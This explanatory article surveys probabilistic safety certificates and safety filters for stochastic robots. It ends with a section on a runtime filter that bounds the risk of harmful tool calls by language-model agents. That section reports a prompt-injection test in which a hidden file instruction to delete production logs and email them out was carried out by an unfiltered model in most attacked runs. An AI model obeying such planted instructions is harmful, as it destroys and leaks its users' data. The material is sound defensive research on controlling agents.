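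For other errors, the missed risk does grow with T. If a model omits a 0.00001 chance of collision at every step, it misses a risk of about 1% over 1,000 steps. To keep the error term Tη/2 at or below 1% over such a run, η must be at most 0.00002. Errors about where the robot goes within the middle of the corridor matter less. If an error only moves probability between states whose values of B differ by at most r, the extra slack is at most ηr/2.

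### Estimating a small rise, or counting whole runs

A designer can also skip the kernel and estimate the average next value of B directly, by sampling many next states from the same state. For values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of n samples falls short of the true average by t or more:

$$\Pr(\text{shortfall of at least } t)\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

A 1,000-step run at 1% risk allows a slack of 0.00001 per step. Estimating the average to within that margin at 95% confidence takes ln(20)/(2 × 0.00001²) samples, or about 15 billion. A robot making ten decisions a second would need 47 years to collect them, and they would cover only one state.

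| What the data establish, at 95% confidence | Steps of data |
|---|---|
| Average of B from one state to within 0.00001, by Hoeffding's inequality | 15 billion |
| The same, if the variance of B's next value is known to be at most 0.00001 | 800,000 |
| Risk of a 1,000-step run at most 1%, from 299 runs without a failure | 299,000 |

The middle row uses Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account. Most of the 15 billion samples are therefore needed only because B might swing between 0 and 1 at every step. A good certificate's value barely changes on most steps, but the designer has to know this rather than assume it. Even then, checking one state takes more driving than the whole-run test, which takes about eight hours.

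Whole-run testing needs so much less data because it measures only the average risk over the starting states in the test. If 0.5% of those states lead to certain collision and the rest are harmless, the robot still passes the 299-run test 22% of the time. The claim of a 1% risk is then true on average, but it doesn't help someone who starts the robot from one of the bad states. A certificate's bound covers every starting state because b0 is a maximum over them.

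The test runs also don't cover a retrained policy, a slipperier floor or a longer run. A certificate built from data has some of the same limits, but the designer can reuse its parts. The kernel describes what each action does, so the designer can check a new policy against the old kernel estimate if the data include the actions that policy takes. If a slipperier floor changes the kernel by at most a known η, the formula above gives the extra risk.

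Testing whole runs is usually better than computing a certificate when the agent's starting states and environment will match those in the test. A certificate is worth the extra work when the designer needs a bound for every starting state, when failures during testing are unacceptable, or when the permitted risk is too small to check by testing. Checking a limit of one in a million, for example, would take about three million runs without a failure. Knowing most of the model from physics also helps a great deal, because data then have to fill in only the rest.

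### Known dynamics, unknown noise

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) study this easier case in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. They have only samples of the disturbances, but they know how a disturbance moves the system, so they can calculate what a recorded disturbance would do in any state.

In one of their methods, a function h is positive on a region inside the safe set, and no sampled push may take the system out of that region. With m adjustable coefficients, a sample of

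$$M\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+m\right)$$

pushes is enough to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the system leaves the region with probability at most ε per step, wherever in the region it is. It then stays inside for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. For a two-dimensional test system with ε = 0.01, they proved a 95% probability of safety over five steps at 99.9% confidence.

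For 1,000 steps at 1% risk, ε has to be about 0.00001. A polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients, so the formula gives a requirement of about 4.4 million pushes. That is far below 15 billion, but each push adds a constraint to the optimisation, and the example with ε = 0.01 took nearly eight minutes with just over 4,000 pushes. The method also gives a rare push the same weight as a common one. For a model of a jet engine, it found no usable region even at ε = 0.99.

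Wu and colleagues' other method keeps the c-martingale condition but replaces the expected value with a sample average and adds a margin τ for the error. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) had used a similar margin, with a number of samples that grows as one over its square. On the two-dimensional system, Wu and colleagues set τ to 0.01, which raised the slack from 0.0007, obtained with the noise distribution known, to 0.0107. Even from a starting value of zero, the bound would become vacuous after about 1,400 steps with the smaller slack and about 93 with the larger. Their formula requires more than eight million samples for a margin of 0.01 and would require a million times as many for a margin of 0.00001.

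Wu and colleagues claim only one-step safety for this method, because its confidence statement holds separately at each state. For any state chosen in advance, the estimate is good with 99.9% confidence. Across 10,000 states, however, the same data set could give wrong estimates at ten of them on average, and a long run may visit those states. A bound for the whole run needs an estimate that is good at all states simultaneously. One remedy is to require more confidence at each point of a grid and limit how fast the estimate can change between points. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping 99.9% confidence across 10,000 points requires about 2.3 times as many samples per point. Wu and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

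### LUCID

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) presents a software tool for the harder case, in which both the dynamics and the noise are unknown. The user supplies the starting set, the unsafe set, the horizon and a list of transitions (state, action, next state). The policy can be any fixed controller, including a neural network.

The theory assumes that transitions are sampled independently, from states and actions spread evenly over their whole ranges. Logs of ordinary runs do not meet this assumption, since each state depends on the last and a competent agent seldom visits dangerous states. The user therefore needs a simulator or some other way to place the system in any chosen state. The data must also include the full state.

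LUCID estimates the expected next value of B with a conditional mean embedding. For a fixed policy, this comes down to a weighted sum over the N recorded next states:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x')\mid x\right]\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i(x)\,B(x_i')$$

The weights depend on how close x is to the state where each transition began, as measured by a kernel function (unrelated to the transition kernel). The tool builds B from a few sine and cosine waves, so the estimate is linear in their unknown coefficients. It can then minimise b0 + cT by linear programming. It imposes the conditions on a lattice of points, with a margin that covers the states in between.

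To allow for estimation error, the user can set a radius ρ around the estimated embedding, and the tool then requires the certificate to work for every embedding within that radius. This reduces the slack by ρκM, where κ reflects the scale of the kernel and M limits the size of the certificate's coefficients. The bound therefore grows by TρκM over the run, just as it grew by Tη/2 before. If the radius is large enough to include the true system with confidence 1 − δ, the bound holds with that confidence.

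Casablanca and colleagues report four benchmarks, each with 1,000 transitions:

| Benchmark | Steps | Reported lower bound on safety | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional linear system | 15 | 93.07% | 1 second |
| Two-dimensional nonlinear system, "Barr₂" | 5 | 63.17% | 4.6 minutes |
| Two-dimensional nonlinear system, "Barr₃" | 5 | 51.63% | 3.3 minutes |
| Car overtaking under a neural controller | 5 | 53.66% | 94 minutes |

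In simulations from selected starting states, 95–100% of runs stayed safe. The gap between this rate and the certified safety probability grows quickly with the horizon. The certificate for Barr₂ has a starting value of about 0.18 and a slack of about 0.04 per step, so its bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour reaches 1 after roughly 20 steps.

The linear system is the halving robot again, starting within 0.5 of the centre and with the unsafe set beginning at 0.9. Its true risk over 15 steps is below one in a billion. If the dynamics are known, a hand calculation with B = (x/0.9)⁸ proves that the risk is below 1%, while LUCID's bound is 6.9%. LUCID's result also depends on the kernel width and number of waves, and other choices gave figures for this system as low as 74.87%.

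A more serious limitation is that the benchmark figures hold only for the model estimated from the data, as Casablanca and colleagues note. The figures come with no confidence level for the real system. The tool can provide one in principle, but the radius this requires may be large.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the radius. With a kernel of scale 1, it is

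$$\rho=\frac{1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt N}$$

With 1,000 transitions and 95% confidence, ρ is 0.109. LUCID's settings for the linear system have κ = 1 and M = 2, so the error allowance would be 0.22 per step, and the bound would be vacuous within five steps. Cutting the total allowance over all 15 steps to 1% would take about 107 million transitions. Even this may be too few, because estimates that must hold at every state usually converge more slowly than 1/√N.

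Majumdar and colleagues use the same kind of estimate while an agent is still learning, and update the policy and the certificate together. They report safety probabilities from 57% for a car on a hill to 97% for an inverted pendulum, and 87% for a simulated humanoid with 376 state variables. These figures may be unreliable for two reasons. Their theorem requires only that some action at each state meets the condition, but the risk depends on the action the policy takes. Their printed formula for the slack also takes a minimum over states, but the slack has to cover the state with the largest rise. If their program follows the formula, the reported probabilities are too high.

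### Certificates from sampled runs

Other methods use whole runs to define a safe region. In *PAS*, Singh and Easwaran (2024) run a trained policy N times in a simulator, which assigns a cost to each step. A run fails if its total cost, with later costs discounted, exceeds a threshold. They discard the k failed runs and fit a linear function of the state that stays non-negative throughout each remaining run. Unlike the certificates described so far, this function has no limit on its average rise.

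The risk bound comes from scenario optimisation, a theory about how well a solution fitted to random samples will hold for new ones. For a function with at most five coefficients, the bound is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\left[k+\ln\frac1\delta+\sqrt{\ln^2\frac1\delta+2k\ln\frac1\delta}\right]$$

With 10,000 runs at 99.999% confidence, they report these probabilities of safety:

| Task | Fully trained policy | Policy trained for less time |
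|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 99.7% | 33.3% |
| Car on a hill | 82.4% | 30.3% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 98.4% | 14.1% |

The test separates good policies from bad ones, but its formula depends only on the number of runs, the number of failures and the confidence level, not on the shape of the fitted region. With no failures in 10,000 runs, it gives a risk of 0.23%, whereas simple counting gives 0.12%. The fitted region is also not a barrier in the strict sense, since for the better steering policy it contained 2,431 recorded states inside the obstacle. A run could spend two steps inside the obstacle and still count as "safe", because each step there added a penalty of 10 and the threshold was 20.

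In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) extend the method to agents that see images. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image. They then fit two linear functions to the compressed states. One marks out a cautious safe region that grows outwards from the starting states, and the other marks out a generous safe region that shrinks inwards. It is uncertain whether states between the two boundaries are safe, so Prashant and Easwaran continue training the policy from starting states that lead there.

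The experiments used 1,000 runs and set δ to 0.001. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the reported bounds on the risk were 0.11 to 0.41 after the initial training and 0.09 to 0.18 after the extra, targeted training. For the pole on a cart, they were 0.21 to 0.48 before the extra training and 0.10 to 0.15 after it. Ordinary training for the same additional time left the upper bounds at 0.45 for Ant and 0.43 for the pole, and the best rival training methods reached 0.24 and 0.19. The targeted training therefore seems to help, but an upper bound of 15% or 18% is still far from safe by most standards.

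The lower bounds are doubtful. The formula that Prashant and Easwaran give for both ends adds an allowance to the observed number of violations:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\left(k+d+\sqrt{2(k+d)\ln\frac1\delta}\right)$$

Here d is one less than the number of fitted coefficients. Adding d to the failure count k gives an upper limit on the risk; a lower limit would require subtraction. For the formula to give Ant's initial 0.11, k + d must be about 77, so at most 7.7% of the runs failed. A proven minimum risk cannot exceed the observed failure rate, so 0.11 cannot be a minimum. Simple counting would also be more precise, since 77 failures in 1,000 runs would put the risk between roughly 5% and 11%, with 99.9% confidence at each end.

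### The true state or the encoding?

Prashant and Easwaran decide whether a run was safe by applying the safety rule before the autoencoder compresses the run. A bound based on the number of failed runs therefore covers the real system, however poor the autoencoder is. The bound holds only if runs in deployment follow the same distribution as the sampled runs, which Prashant and Easwaran assume.

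The safe region, by contrast, consists of encodings, so two true states with the same encoding are either both inside it or both outside. A single image of an upright pole, for instance, does not show whether the pole is still or falling fast. If 99% of the states behind an encoding are harmless and 1% lead to certain failure, the failure rate for that encoding is 1%, and the region may well include it, but an agent that starts in one of the bad states will fail every time. The autoencoder may also give an unfamiliar image an encoding inside the region, even though no sampled run visited the state it shows.

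The region thus describes average behaviour over the true states that share an encoding, in the proportions found in the sample. Unlike an ordinary certificate, it gives no bound for each true state. A designer with a simulator can look for differences between these states by starting new runs from true states whose encodings lie in the region and counting failures separately for slow and fast poles.

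## Enforcing the condition while the agent runs

The methods so far check a policy without changing its actions. A safety filter, or shield, sits between the policy and the motors and replaces any action that would break the safety condition. The bound then depends only on the actions that reach the motors, so the policy can be an unverified network, and retraining it does not invalidate the bound. However, the filter needs a model of what each action does, and it must find a permitted action at every step.

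### The nearest permitted action

Filter designers usually measure safety by a margin h, which is negative on unsafe states and zero or more elsewhere. The margin is a control barrier function if, from every state, at least one action u preserves a fixed fraction a of it:

$$h(F(x,u)) \ge a\,h(x)$$

Here F(x, u) is the next state if there is no noise, and a is between 0 and 1. At each step, the filter picks the action nearest to the policy's proposal among those that satisfy this inequality.

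Suppose the corridor robot can shift sideways by any amount in one step, its margin is h = 1 − x², and a is 0.9. At x = 0.8 the margin is 0.36, so the next margin must be at least 0.324, which allows positions up to 0.822. If the policy proposes a shift of 0.1 towards the wall, the filter cuts it to 0.022, but it leaves a proposal to return to the centre unchanged.

Without noise, the margin after k steps is at least a^k times its starting value, so it never becomes negative and the robot stays safe for any a. The value of a only determines how early the filter starts to slow the robot's approach to the wall.

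### Correcting for noise

For random systems, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, apply the inequality to the average next margin:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(x_{k+1}) \mid x_k = x\right] \ge a\,h(x)$$

Many filters instead compute the margin at the average next position, which is easier but generally differs from the average margin. If the robot aims for position m and receives a random push with a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin at its average position is 1 − m², but its average margin is 1 − m² − 0.01. Here the simpler filter overstates the average margin by 0.01 at every step, and over 100 steps the errors add up to 1, the largest margin possible in the corridor.

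Any concave margin function (one that curves downwards) gives an error in this direction, by Jensen's inequality. Cosner and colleagues bound the error by λ/2 times the total variance of the noise, where λ is the largest curvature of h. In the corridor λ is 2 and the variance is 0.01, so the bound is 0.01. Their filter subtracts this amount from the predicted margin, which lowers the furthest permitted aim from 0.822 to 0.816.

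They tested the correction on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a path seven metres long and one metre wide. They estimated the noise from 15 minutes of walking. They then ran 50 trials each with no filter, an ordinary filter and the corrected filter. The corrected filter gave the fewest and smallest departures from the path. In another test, a policy pushed a sliding mass hard towards the wall of a square. Over 500 trials, the filter that allowed for noise again gave fewer and smaller violations than the one that ignored it.

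### What the filter guarantees over a run

If h never exceeds H, then B = 1 − h/H is a barrier certificate of the kind that takes account of the pull back towards safety, with a in place of 1/α and β = 1 − a. The bound is

$$\text{risk within } T \text{ steps} \le 1-\frac{h_0}{H}\,a^T$$

where h0 is the starting margin. With a = 0.9, a robot starting in the centre has a risk bound of 65% over ten steps and more than 99.99% over 100. So a filter that gives complete safety without noise can guarantee almost nothing with it. The four-legged robot's filter used a = 0.99, for which the bound passes 63% after 100 filter decisions. Its good results support the correction but say little about the bound.

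The bound is so high partly because it has to cover policies that always go as close to the wall as the filter permits. With a = 0.9, a robot at 0.8 may aim for 0.816, which gives it a 3.3% chance of hitting the wall on the next step. At 0.95 it may aim for 0.95 again, with a 31% chance of hitting the wall. A learned policy that earns more reward near the wall could well behave like this. The filter meets its condition at every step, but the condition allows the policy to use up a tenth of its margin each time.

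Limiting the risk to 1% over 1,000 steps requires an a of at least 0.99999. The margin 1 − x² does not allow such a high a, because even a robot that aims exactly for the centre has an average next margin of only 0.99. With h = 1 − x⁴, a can be as high as 0.9997, and the 100-step bound for a robot starting within 0.25 of the centre falls to 3.3%. But that filter interferes a great deal. It would require a robot only 0.1 from the centre to aim within 0.04 of it, even though the robot is in no danger.

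Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, get tighter bounds by constraining the average of a curved function of the margin. Their theorem also covers margins with no upper limit. On an open floor with one straight wall, let h be the distance to the wall and constrain the average of exp(−θh) for some positive θ. If the filter never lets the robot aim closer to the wall than it already is, and σ is the standard deviation of the push, choosing the best θ gives

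$$\text{risk within } T \text{ steps} \le \exp\left(-\frac{h_0^2}{2T\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the robot starts at a distance of 1 from the wall and σ = 0.1, the bound on its risk of hitting the wall is 0.7% over ten steps and 61% over 100. If it must instead aim 0.05 further away at every step, its risk of ever hitting the wall is below 0.005%.

Other filters require the next state to be safe with high probability, such as 99.9%. The remaining risk at each step still compounds over a long run.

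### A false guarantee of safety for all time

Clark stated a much stronger result for continuous time in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020; published in *Automatica* in 2021). Wherever h is positive, its average rate of change must be at least −h, which is the continuous-time version of keeping a fixed fraction of the margin. According to the theorem, a system that meets this condition stays safe forever with probability 1.

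*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the claim that the condition guarantees safety with probability 1. Its counterexample is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no steering. Let x be the position, call it safe while x is at least 0, and set h = x. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is above −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But a walk that starts at 1 and gains a variance of 1 per unit of time has a 32% chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92% chance by time 100, and it is certain to cross eventually.

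The proof compared h with a second process that was meant to stay below it. It split time at the moments when h crossed a chosen level, downwards and then upwards, and showed by induction that the comparison held on each interval between crossings. This proves the comparison for the whole run only if the intervals together cover the run. But once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any later interval, however short. All the later crossing times therefore coincide with the first, and the induction proves nothing beyond that moment.

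Clark, a co-author of the refutation, had used the same induction for a second type of barrier function, one that becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set. So and colleagues found a different proof for that type and used it to correct the condition. If μ is the average rate of change of h and s is the strength of its noise, the corrected condition is

$$\mu-\frac{s^2}{h}\ge -h^2\,\kappa(h)$$

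where κ is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. This limits the average rate of increase of 1/h to κ(h).

When κ(h) never exceeds some constant c, the c-martingale bound shows why this works. We can use 1/(nh) as the certificate for any positive number n. It reaches 1 when the margin h has shrunk to 1/n, so the probability of this happening by time t is at most (1/h0 + ct)/n. A continuous path has to pass through every such level before it reaches zero, and n can be as large as we like, so the probability of reaching zero by time t is 0.

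However, the steering must be strong enough to meet the condition. Near the edge of the safe set, s²/h grows without limit, so the push back towards safety must also grow without limit, and fast enough. With noise of strength 1, a push of 1/√h still leaves a positive probability of reaching the edge, while a push of 1/(2h) is enough to prevent it. No motor can push without limit, and with a digital controller, noise can also carry the robot across the edge between two decisions.

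So and colleagues list five later papers that relied on the false theorem. The theorem's condition does bound the risk over a limited time. If h never exceeds H, the risk by time t is at most 1 − (h0/H)e^(−t). Readers can test a claim that a system is certain to stay safe under noise by trying its condition on Brownian motion with no control, which takes one line here. They can also check what stops the noise from carrying the system out of the safe set. The noise might fade at the edge, the push away from the edge might grow fast enough, or the noise might be bounded and the safe set might contain a region that the noise cannot push the system out of. If none of these applies, the claim is probably wrong.

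### Constraining the long-run probability

A filter can also work with the long-run probability of safety itself. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, define S(x) as the probability that a system in state x stays safe for a window of fixed length under a specified policy. This is one minus the value function for that window. They compute S in advance, for example by simulation, and require each action to satisfy

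$$\text{average rate of change of } S \ge -k\left(S(x)-(1-\varepsilon)\right)$$

with k positive. While S is above the target 1 − ε it may fall, but at the target it may not fall on average, and below the target it must rise. If S starts above the target, its average over all runs therefore never drops below it. For many systems the constraint is linear in the action, so the filter can check it quickly while the agent runs, even though S looks far ahead.

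The theorem covers each window separately, not the whole run. With ε = 10%, a different tenth of the runs could fail in each of ten successive windows, so every run would fail once. The theorem also requires the filter to meet the constraint at all times, including after a failure. This is possible if the agent can raise S again, as a car does when it steers back after crossing a lane marking. In this form, the theorem does not apply to irreversible harm, such as a robot breaking an arm, because the robot cannot raise S again afterwards.

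Wang and colleagues compared their filter with three one-step methods on a system that is safe above 1, starts at 3 and has strong noise. The first method used the condition from the refuted theorem, the second required the condition to hold with 90% probability, and the third constrained the average of the worst outcomes. When each filter always took the riskiest action it permitted, only theirs kept the average of S near 0.9. They then added a trap at 1.5, which is still a safe position. At or below it, steering stops working and the system drifts into the unsafe region. Their filter kept the average near 0.8, while for all the others it fell to zero.

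The comparison shows the value of looking ahead, but two details are puzzling. The policy that the filter was meant to correct pulls the system towards the unsafe region and has a less than 50% chance of keeping it safe for even one unit of time, so the reported 0.9 must assume a safer policy afterwards. The 0.8 in the second test is also below the 90% target, perhaps because no action can satisfy the constraint once the system is in the trap. The rival methods also used much less information, since Wang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated runs for each estimate of S.

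*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, November 2025) extended the method to a car that has to estimate the road's friction as it drives. In 30 simulations on ice with a 90% target, the car met the target however far ahead its controller planned. Two other controllers kept the car in its lane when they planned 20 steps ahead, but not when they planned 10.

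The adaptive method averages S over the current estimate of friction, so a bad estimate gives a wrong probability until measurements correct it. In a test of this, a user told a language model that an icy road was dry, and the model set starting estimates averaging 0.82 to 0.90, when the true friction was between 0.3 and 0.4. The estimates then settled at about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94–100% of those runs. The language model can also set how far the car may stray before it counts as unsafe. If that limit is too generous, a guarantee of staying within it doesn't ensure that the car is safe.

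### A walking robot

Cosner and colleagues (2024) combined a filter with the bound from Freedman's inequality. They simulated a simplified two-legged robot that walks around a circular obstacle at three steps a second and controls where it places its feet. The margin is the distance to the obstacle, a function that curves upwards. This curvature makes the set of permitted actions awkward to search, so the filter replaces the obstacle's edge with a straight line just in front of the robot. The average margin from a straight line equals the margin at the average position, so the filter needs no correction for noise.

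Each step adds a random disturbance of size at most d. Cosner and colleagues show that no surprise in the margin exceeds 5d/3 and that its variance is at most d²/2. For several values of d and a, they ran 5,000 trials and compared the proportion of runs that hit the obstacle with the theoretical bound. They also calculated how soon the worst possible disturbances could cause a collision. This worst-case analysis guarantees zero risk before that time but gives no useful limit after it, whereas the Freedman bound weakens gradually as d grows.

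The formula shows how much the disturbance limit matters. Suppose the robot starts one metre from the obstacle and takes 30 steps.

| Fraction of margin kept, a | Disturbance limit, d | Bound on collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.025 m | about 1 in 8 million |
| 0.99 | 0.05 m | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 m | 23% |
| 0.90 | 0.05 m | 98% |

Doubling d from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the bound more than thirtyfold. Relaxing the filter from 0.99 to 0.90 raises it even more, because the robot can then lose 96% of its margin over the 30 steps. The smallest of these figures is far too low to check with 5,000 trials.

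### When no action satisfies the condition

The bound for a filtered run holds only if the filter finds a permitted action at every step, as Fushimi and colleagues state. Sometimes no such action exists, as in the exact centre of the corridor with h = 1 − x² and a = 0.995, where noise alone reduces the average margin to 0.99. The robot is in no danger there, so the designer should lower a or choose a flatter function.

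In other cases the robot really is in danger. If it is sliding towards the wall faster than its steering can correct, no action will keep enough margin, and the filter should have acted several steps earlier. A margin based only on position cannot warn of this, because at a given position it is the same whether the robot is at rest or sliding fast. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues reports that ordinary barrier constraints on lane position had no solution for the car on ice. This is probably because the controller sets how fast the steering angle changes, which takes several steps to affect the car's position. Including speed and heading in the margin can help, as can a constraint on the long-run probability.

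A filter still has to output something when it finds no permitted action. A common choice is the action that misses the condition by the least. The designer can include these misses in the bound. If the expected rise in the certificate B exceeds the permitted slack c by s_k at step k, then

$$\text{risk within } T \text{ steps} \le b_0+cT+\mathbb{E}\left[s_0+s_1+\dots+s_{T-1}\right]$$

For example, if one run in ten has five such steps and B rises 0.02 too much at each, the bound increases by 0.1 × 5 × 0.02, or one percentage point. The filter can use its model to calculate and record each excess, but the average over runs must be estimated from data, so the resulting bound also needs a confidence level.

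## Applying the method to language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command, and it chooses each call after seeing the result of the last. It lacks three things that the corridor robot's certificates relied on. A few numbers described the robot's position and motion, but the agent's next call can depend on its whole transcript, the growing record of every instruction, call and reply. Nobody has equations for how a file server or a customer will respond to a call. Whether an email leaks a secret also depends on what the email means, whereas a collision can be identified from the robot's position.

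Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, fill these gaps for small software tasks. They put a filter between the language model and its tools, and bound the risk for any model behind the filter without modelling its behaviour.

### From a transcript to a few facts

An engineer picks a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "the agent has write access", "the agent is inside a protected directory" and "an irreversible call has executed". A program reads their values from the transcript, and together these values form the state. Four conditions give at most 16 states, so the backward recursion for the exact risk is a small calculation. Twenty conditions give up to about a million states, so the engineer has to keep the list short.

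The actions are types of tool call, and a type can include details that matter for safety, such as which directory a deletion affects. One action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task.

The method needs four assumptions. The next state must depend only on the present state and the call, not on the rest of the transcript. Harm must be permanent, so a run that enters the unsafe set stays there. HALT must always be safe. Finally, the environment must respond to a call the same way whichever model issued it. The assumption about HALT is reasonable for an agent drafting a report, but less so for one halfway through moving a database, unless the tools can undo a partial move.

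For each state, the filter lists the permitted calls, which always include HALT. When the model outputs a forbidden call, the software can end the task or reject the call and prompt the model again. A rejected call never runs, so it leaves the state unchanged and does not count as a step.

### A bound for every model behind the filter

If the transition kernel were known, the engineer could run the recursion assuming the model always picks the permitted call with the highest chance of eventual harm. No model limited to permitted calls could have a higher risk of harm, even if it used the whole transcript or chose at random, because only the current state and the call affect what happens next.

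In practice, the kernel has to be estimated from logs. For each pair of state and call, Baheri and Wei count how often each next state followed. The agent's earlier results influence which calls it makes later, so the number of samples for a pair depends on the outcomes. They therefore fix a number n for each pair before looking at the data and use only the first n outcomes. If a pair has fewer than n, they assume nothing about its probabilities.

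For the other pairs, they allow any probabilities within an L1 distance ρ of the observed frequencies, where

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}}$$

Here k is the number of states the call could lead to, and R is the number of pairs. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probabilities for every pair lie within these limits. The engineer must supply the list of possible next states. Listing too many loosens the bound, and omitting a possible one invalidates it.

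The recursion then takes the worst case over both the permitted calls and the allowed probabilities:

$$\bar V_i(s)=\max_{a\text{ permitted in }s}\ \max_{q\text{ within limits}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bar V_{i-1}(s')$$

The inner maximum is easy to compute by moving up to ρ/2 of the probability from the safest possible next states to the most dangerous ones. The value at the starting state with T steps remaining bounds the risk of the run. Since the limits describe the environment and not the model, the operator can install a new model without recomputing anything.

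The engineer can choose the filter after seeing the logs, because the limits hold for all pairs at once. Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting every call in every state, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound meets the target, prioritising calls that a competent agent seldom needs. It can always meet the target, because a filter that permits only HALT has no risk, although the agent can't do any work under that filter.

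### Where the length of the run comes in

The functions $\bar V_i$ form a certificate of the kind Mazouz and colleagues use, with one function for each number of steps remaining. For any permitted call, and any probabilities within the limits, the average value of $\bar V_{i-1}$ after the call is at most the value of $\bar V_i$ before it. The slack is therefore zero at every step, and the risk is at most the starting value.

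The estimation error remains, however, because the starting value now includes it. Each backward step can move another ρ/2 of probability to the worst outcome. Baheri and Wei show that, if every relevant pair has enough data, the bound can exceed the true worst-case risk by an amount that grows in proportion to T and shrinks with the square root of the number of logged runs.

For example, suppose the logs contain 1,000 calls that send an email, all harmless, but harm is on the list of possible outcomes. With 20 pairs and 95% confidence, ρ is 0.116, so the recursion must use a 5.8% risk for each email. For ten emails, the allowed risk rises to 45%. The formula is very cautious for rare outcomes. Counting harmless calls directly, as with the 299 clean runs earlier, gives 0.6% per email at the same overall confidence, and 5.8% for ten emails. Even with that method, showing that the risk over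 1,000 emails is below 1% would take about 600,000 harmless emails in the logs.

Only calls that could bring harm closer add to the total, so a thousand file reads add nothing if no possible outcome of a read brings harm closer. An engineer can therefore limit the risk from emails by including a counter in the state and permitting, say, three emails per task. By the direct count, that risk is then at most 1.8%, however long the task lasts.

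### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tried the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where the exact risk is easy to compute. The agent has 16 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite corner, the nine central cells are unsafe, and 16% of moves slip. Without a filter, the worst possible controller enters the unsafe cells almost every time.

They drew 100 separate data sets of 2,500 runs and 100 of 12,000 runs, and built a filter with a 10% risk limit from each. The true worst-case risk was below the certified figure in all 200 cases. The certified risk averaged 0.076 and the true worst-case risk 0.002 with the smaller data sets, compared with 0.074 and 0.008 with the larger ones. The true risk rose with more data because the program could meet the limit while forbidding fewer moves. For one filter, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 runs to 0.023 with 120,000.

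Using only the first n outcomes makes the filter more restrictive. One filter built from 12,000 runs blocked 50.5% of the available moves, and using all the data would have cut this to 25.5%.

The second test is closer to real use. An agent with tools to read, write, delete, send and change permissions must get confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. It can cause harm by giving itself write access to that directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then using the send tool. Baheri and Wei built five filters from logs of 4,000 runs by a competent agent that never does either of these things, and compared the filters over ten steps.

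| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial controller | Calls forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids any pair seen fewer than ten times | none given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Treats observed frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

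The competent agent finished the task in 99% of runs with each filter, so its success rate could not be used to identify the dangerous filters. Treating the observed frequencies as exact fails because the harmful calls never appear in the logs, so the calculation assigns them a probability of zero. Baheri and Wei's method makes worst-case assumptions about calls that are missing from the logs.

The certified bound of zero probably comes more from the engineer's list of possible outcomes than from the statistics. The 4.2% is four pairs out of 96, and forbidding them seems to block every listed way of causing harm. If so, the bound would still be zero after a thousand steps. But an engineer who did not know that deleting and then sending could do damage would have left that outcome off the list, and the certificate would have been false.

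The next experiment put language models behind the same filter without refitting it. It used seven controllers: Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings, and the scripted agent. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out, an attack known as prompt injection. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. From this count alone, the average unsafe rate with the filter is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

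The largest model was harmless unless attacked, but without the filter it carried out the attack in 31 of the 39 runs. The filter blocked the injected deletions and left the model's success rate at 55.3%. The filter raised the middle model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal the model went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. At the less random setting, the smallest model began every run with a forbidden change of permissions and never finished the task.

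### Facts left out of the state

The method depends on the chosen facts capturing everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as on the current state and call. They found no significant dependence on the previous state in either environment. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven pairs it could check.

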